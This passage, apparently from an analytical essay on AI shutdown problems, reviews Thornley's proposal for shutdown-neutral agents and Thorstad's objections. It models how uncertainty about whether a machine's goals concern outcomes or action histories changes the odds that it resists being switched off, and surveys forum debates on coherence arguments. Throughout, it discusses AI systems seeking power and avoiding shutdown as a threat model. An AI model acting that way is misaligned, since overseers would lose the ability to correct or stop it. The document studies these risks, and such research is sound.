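where Pr(*l*) is the probability of length *l*. With two possible lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90/10 split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length, and averages this fraction over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents were close to the maximum on both.

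An agent with a high neutrality score chooses between trajectory lengths at random. The behaviour that matters for shutdown is refusing to give up anything for better odds of survival, and a high score doesn't establish that by itself. Inferring it depends on Thornley's argument that competent agents won't give anything up to shift probability between options they have no preference among.

### Thorstad's objections

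Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept the money. This person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can in a life of any given length, but overlooks that it could have lived longer and done more good.

In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets two, while a neutral agent gets 1.5 on average. Thorstad observes that the loss can grow without limit as the long game offers more coins. But it stays below half of what the ordinary agent gets when the neutral agent chooses evenly between two lengths. The loss is larger if the neutral agent is uncertain how long the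 game will last and pressing the button has a small drawback, because then it never presses the button. If the long game offers 100 coins, the agent may end up with about one.

This drawback also matters outside games. A neutral delivery robot wouldn't spend even a second getting out of the way of a lorry that would destroy it, although it would avoid damage that left it running. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thorstad grants that such a drawback might be worth accepting, depending on how likely machines are to resist shutdown in the first place.

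Thorstad thinks the case for expecting resistance to shutdown is weaker than it looks. Thornley had proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its off-switch will reliably prevent people from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the consequences of what it does to the switch. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes may well care whether it disobeys a request. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it has found, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can also change what an agent believes, because it suggests that carrying on would do harm.

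The disputed assumption restricts what goals can be about. It rules out any path term that concerns the switch, including the veto and, where tampering reduces people's control, Byrnes's second score. Thornley doesn't deny that an agent could have such a concern, but he doubts that training can produce it reliably. Designers may reward the wrong thing, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can yet check what it has learned. He offers POST as a third line of defence, for machines that turn out neither to share people's goals nor to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

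## Predicting an agent whose kind of goal is unknown

A robot that wants coffee on the desk and dislikes forcing doors has one goal with two parts, which it weighs against each other whenever it chooses. A different case is an observer who thinks a robot cares either only about the coffee or only about its own sequence of movements, but doesn't know which. Here the uncertainty is the observer's, and the robot has no competing parts of a goal to weigh.

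A machine that weighed outcomes against equally large path values favoured On for 94 per cent of goals when it had 1,000 or more paths to each end state. But an observer who thinks the machine is equally likely to care only about end states or only about exact histories should expect On with a probability of 72 per cent. Extra paths don't raise that probability, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine doesn't care about end states at all.

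### What uncertainty does to the odds

Let *w* be the probability that the machine has an arbitrary goal about histories, and suppose that otherwise its goal is about final outcomes. If the machine can go on pressing dead keys after Off, the probability that it favours On is

*w*/2 + (1 − *w*) × 16/17.

The table also gives the odds for a machine with 1,024 keys, each of which leads to its own end state after On.

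| Probability of a goal about histories (*w*) | Share for On, 16 keys | Odds for On, 16 keys | Odds for On, 1,024 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 16 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 15 to 1 | 167 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 8.7 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 2.6 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 54% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The loss is clearer in odds than in percentages. Even a 10 per cent chance of a goal about histories almost halves the odds that a prediction of On is right. Someone who always predicts On is wrong one time in 17 when *w* is zero, more than one time in four when *w* is 0.5, and nearly half the time when *w* is 0.9.

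The last column shows that a stronger convergence result for outcomes can't make up for this. However many end states can be reached through On, the odds stay below (2 − *w*)/*w* to 1, which is 19 to 1 at *w* = 0.1. Beyond a certain point, a better estimate of *w* helps an observer more than another theorem about final outcomes.

If Off ends the list of actions, both kinds of goal favour On by at least 16 to 1, so *w* hardly matters for this choice. It would still matter for a choice between earning money and spinning in a circle. Setting *w* to zero doesn't make every choice predictable, because the rankings by power that Tarsney studies leave many pairs of situations unranked.

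### Which goals within a domain are likely

The one half in the formula comes from giving every history an independent value, and the 16/17 comes from doing the same for end states. Drawing goals another way could change either number without changing *w*.

The choice of *w* is partly a choice about how to draw goals. Goals about final outcomes are a special case of goals about histories, and assigning independent random values to 32 histories has no chance of producing one. So an observer who sets *w* at 0.5 is drawing goals about histories with half of the probability on that tiny subset.

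Simplicity is the most natural reason to think some goals are more likely than others. A simplicity prior halves a goal's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that specifies it. In the comments on Turner's essay on histories, a reader asked whether such a prior would overturn his results. Rohin Shah answered that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. Given a program for a goal that doesn't favour power, one can add a step that swaps some of the values it assigns. This gives many goals that do favour power and are only slightly more complex.

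Another participant objected that the program also has to specify which swap to make. Suppose a goal that ranks Off first has probability *P*, and 16 variants each swap Off with a different end state after On. Picking one of the 16 takes 4 bits, so this method guarantees each variant a probability of only *P*/16. Together, the 16 variants are guaranteed only *P*, which is no more than the original goal has alone. The program also needs fixed instructions for finding and making the swap, and if these take *c* bits, the combined guarantee drops to *P*/2^*c*.

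Shah accepted the correction and claimed only that power-seeking would be at worst a little less probable than its absence, and probably more likely than this bound suggested. The objector replied that *c* isn't small, because the program that checks which swaps work must contain a description of the whole decision problem, which takes well over 100 bits even in a very simple case. At 100 bits, the bound guarantees only that power-seeking is at least about 10^-30 times as probable as its absence. Shah then retracted his original claim, though he still thought that similar results would probably hold in practice, with a weaker effect.

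(Turner had to correct the same mistake in an earlier post. He had treated *c* as independent of the environment, but his program took the environment as an input, and the length of the input has to count. Otherwise, any text would be free to compute, by giving it to a program that returns whatever it receives.)

The objector acknowledged that the power-seeking goals might still be likely. They may have short descriptions that don't involve a swap. If all 17 end states have equally short names in a language, On keeps its 16/17 share. If Off takes 3 bits to name and each of the others takes 7, the 16 others together are only as likely as Off to be the favourite, so On's share drops to one half even though the goals are still about final outcomes.

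Turner answered the reader differently, arguing that reasonably simple goals can make any sequence of actions best. A short program can specify a goal that assigns 1 if the agent takes a certain action at a certain step after a certain history, and 0 otherwise. Such programs are about equally easy to write for every action. In the shutdown example, "Off, then key 7" and "On, then key 3" each take 5 bits to name. Turner therefore expected that a simplicity prior would change the numbers for goals about histories but would not produce convergence.

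That seems right, but it supports only the one half in the formula and doesn't determine *w*. Simplicity bears on *w* in another way. If the machine presses ten keys after its first choice, a goal with a separate value for every history needs a table of about 2.2 trillion numbers, while a goal about 17 end states needs only 17. A simplicity prior nearly rules out goals that need the huge table, but not goals like "never press the same key twice", which depend on the path but can be stated briefly.

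Turner said that there are many simple ways to write a goal that depends on past actions, and a critic replied that the simple ones are a very small fraction of all such goals. Both can be true. Shah expects a machine with an explicitly written utility function to pursue recognisable goals most of the time, because a function that someone has written down must be fairly simple. This is some reason to lower *w* for such machines, but how much to lower it depends on which descriptions count as short, which the idea of simplicity doesn't determine.

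### Whether a goal is the best way to predict the machine

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* presents Shah's construction, which gives a utility function for any behaviour. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez replies that he thinks the construction is technically sound but misses something, because a theory that fits any behaviour after the fact is useless for predicting it. He compares using such a theory to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it.

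Fernandez compares two programs that predict the twitching robot. One just prints "twitch" again and again. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one that scores highest under a utility function that favours twitching. The second program is longer but predicts no better. A chess program is different, because most people predict its next move better by asking what they would do to win than by working through its code. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximiser of expected utility. He expects most such systems to seek computing power and avoid being switched off.

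Shah answered that he had suggested a similar definition himself, but that it proves too much as an argument about danger. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, and they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. This works against a version in which the best model depends on who is doing the predicting. It works less well against the version about the shortest program, since that program would presumably describe a laptop's software and not its wishes. (The shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed number of bits. For a system as simple as the twitching robot, that number could be large enough to reverse the verdict.)

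Another reply said that the definition should cover mice without implying that mice are dangerous, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the maximiser in one's best model of it becomes more powerful. Another commenter was sympathetic but doubted that the test would help with a new design, because finding out whether a maximiser predicts the system well requires working out what the system does, which would already show whether it deceives people.

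The test helps less in estimating *w* than it first appears to. It reclassifies the twitching robot from an agent with a strange goal about histories to a machine with no goal, but the forecast still has to cover it. If such machines are as likely to choose Off as On, reclassifying them doesn't change the forecast.

The test also allows some goals about histories. If a robot always finds a route across a room that never crosses itself, in thousands of different rooms and even when this takes a lot of planning, the shortest way to predict it may well be to say that it wants such a route, which is a goal about the path. Fernandez argues that even a very odd goal, written as an exact description of how the world should go, would give a machine reason to stay on and get more computing power. This is true if the machine needs those things to make the description come true, but if the description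 includes its early shutdown, it needs to switch off.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that any behaviour is compatible with coherence but argues that we should ask instead whether coherence makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

Her main point is that behaviour can look coherent from outside while the preferences behind it conflict. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and will probably drive off once the argument ends. Similarly, a twitching creature might want exactly those twitches, or it might twitch because its urges conflict. If they do, and it can notice and correct this, its behaviour will change.

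Another of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The assistant may like that sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and also to have money, it has wasted a dollar a week, which gives it a reason to change how it chooses and gives its makers a reason to fix it. A competitor that doesn't waste money may also do better.

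Grace then argues that such reforms usually leave an agent wanting much the same things with less conflict. Someone who will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of red and blue trades. An agent that no longer undoes its own work also has more effect on the world. So she expects reform to make agents more goal-directed on average and rarely to produce a twitching robot.

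She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. People are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and a creature without anything like preferences may not feel the pressure at all. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further by disputing the premise that agents who don't maximise expected utility must end up choosing one strategy when another would be better whatever happens. If that is right, an agent could stop wasting money without maximising expected utility.

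But suppose the pressure is strong. Take 100 machines whose preferences conflict so badly that they choose between Off and On at random. The conflict is about end states in 70 of them and about which histories to bring about in the other 30. If reform resolves each conflict without changing what it is about, the share that favour On rises from 50 per cent to about 81 per cent. The pressure makes a large difference, but *w* stays at 0.3. If Grace is right, becoming coherent rarely turns a concern with outcomes into a concern with histories. Her argument also gives little reason to expect the opposite change.

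One of Grace's own examples shows this. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't incoherent, so it has no internal reason to change. But its owner might want different things and so have a reason to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. Grace also expects AI systems with preferences to start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. That would keep *w* low, but it is a prediction about how people build these systems.

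### The assumption that coherence leaves out

Shah told Grace that her argument works if the agent cares about things and those things are probably simple, but that this assumes goal-directedness from the start. He was objecting to a shorter argument, that a superintelligence would be rational, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue convergent subgoals, leading to human extinction. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and at best questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

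Grace suggested a distinction that brought them close to agreement. An agent weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence pressure can take an agent from weakly having goals to strongly having them, but Shah doubted whether every intelligent system has goals even weakly. After the exchange, Grace wrote AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary that Shah said looked good to him. In it, she accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

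Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, had the more basic complaint that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it. He compared utility to the health points a computer game character loses when hit. One could prove theorems about health points, and a doctor might even use the points to decide which patient to treat first, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would fail. If Ngo is right, *w* may not describe a definite fact about a machine, but it could still be useful as a summary of how far a forecaster trusts the model of final outcomes.

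Elsewhere Shah gave an example of such an assumption: there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Without that assumption, one can't tell whether an agent that pays to travel in a circle is wasting money or enjoying the trip. If the assistant doesn't care about spending as such, paying an extra dollar for nothing is clearly a mistake. The reply was that any coherence argument already specifies what the agent is coherent about, so this isn't an extra assumption. Both sides agreed that rationality alone doesn't imply convergence, and they disagreed mostly about what to call an "assumption".

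In the shutdown example, if the resource is key presses, a machine that doesn't value them for their own sake gives the same value to all 16 histories after Off, so On is better for 16/17 of goals. If the resource is electricity, the machine may still care which keys it presses, and the share stays at one half. So assuming that an agent is indifferent to a resource for its own sake lowers *w* only as far as the resource covers the things about a path that the agent might care about, and an agent indifferent to money may still care about promises.

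Knowing how an agent was trained might help predict its behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to Shah's argument that way, saying that almost any training environment which grades later outcomes will penalise a system that goes round in circles, as natural selection did with animals. Another participant answered that this is a good argument about what developers will do, and that coherence becomes relevant only afterwards. He gave the example of a class of teenagers who trade pretend shares and care only about making the prices show their favourite funny numbers. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The response was that such traders soon run out of money, and anyone who does take the profits will dominate the trading.

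That response changes what the forecast is about. If nine traders in ten want funny numbers, *w* is 0.9 for a trader picked at random, but it may be close to zero for the trader who holds a pretend dollar picked at random. Competition gives us more reason to expect outcome goals in the most influential agents than in any particular machine.

Training on outcomes is the most direct reason for a low *w*, and it gets stronger as developers train systems on longer tasks graded by the result. But this training penalises a concern with the path only when that concern lowers the grade. A machine that avoids one key whenever another works just as well still gets full marks. When a task ends at shutdown, developers also don't grade what the machine does afterwards, so the grades can't show whether it cares about dead keys.

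A particular machine's choices are also evidence. An observer who starts with *w* at 50 per cent should lower it to 35 per cent if the machine chooses On and raise it to 89 per cent if it chooses Off. If the machine chooses On in five such problems, and its preferences in each are independent, *w* falls to 4 per cent and the probability of On in a sixth problem is 92 per cent. However, a simple goal about histories, such as always pressing On first, would also produce five On choices. A more informative test offers the machine two routes to nearly the same end state, with one end state slightly better than the other. If the machine repeatedly gives up the better end state for the sake of the route, it cares about the route.
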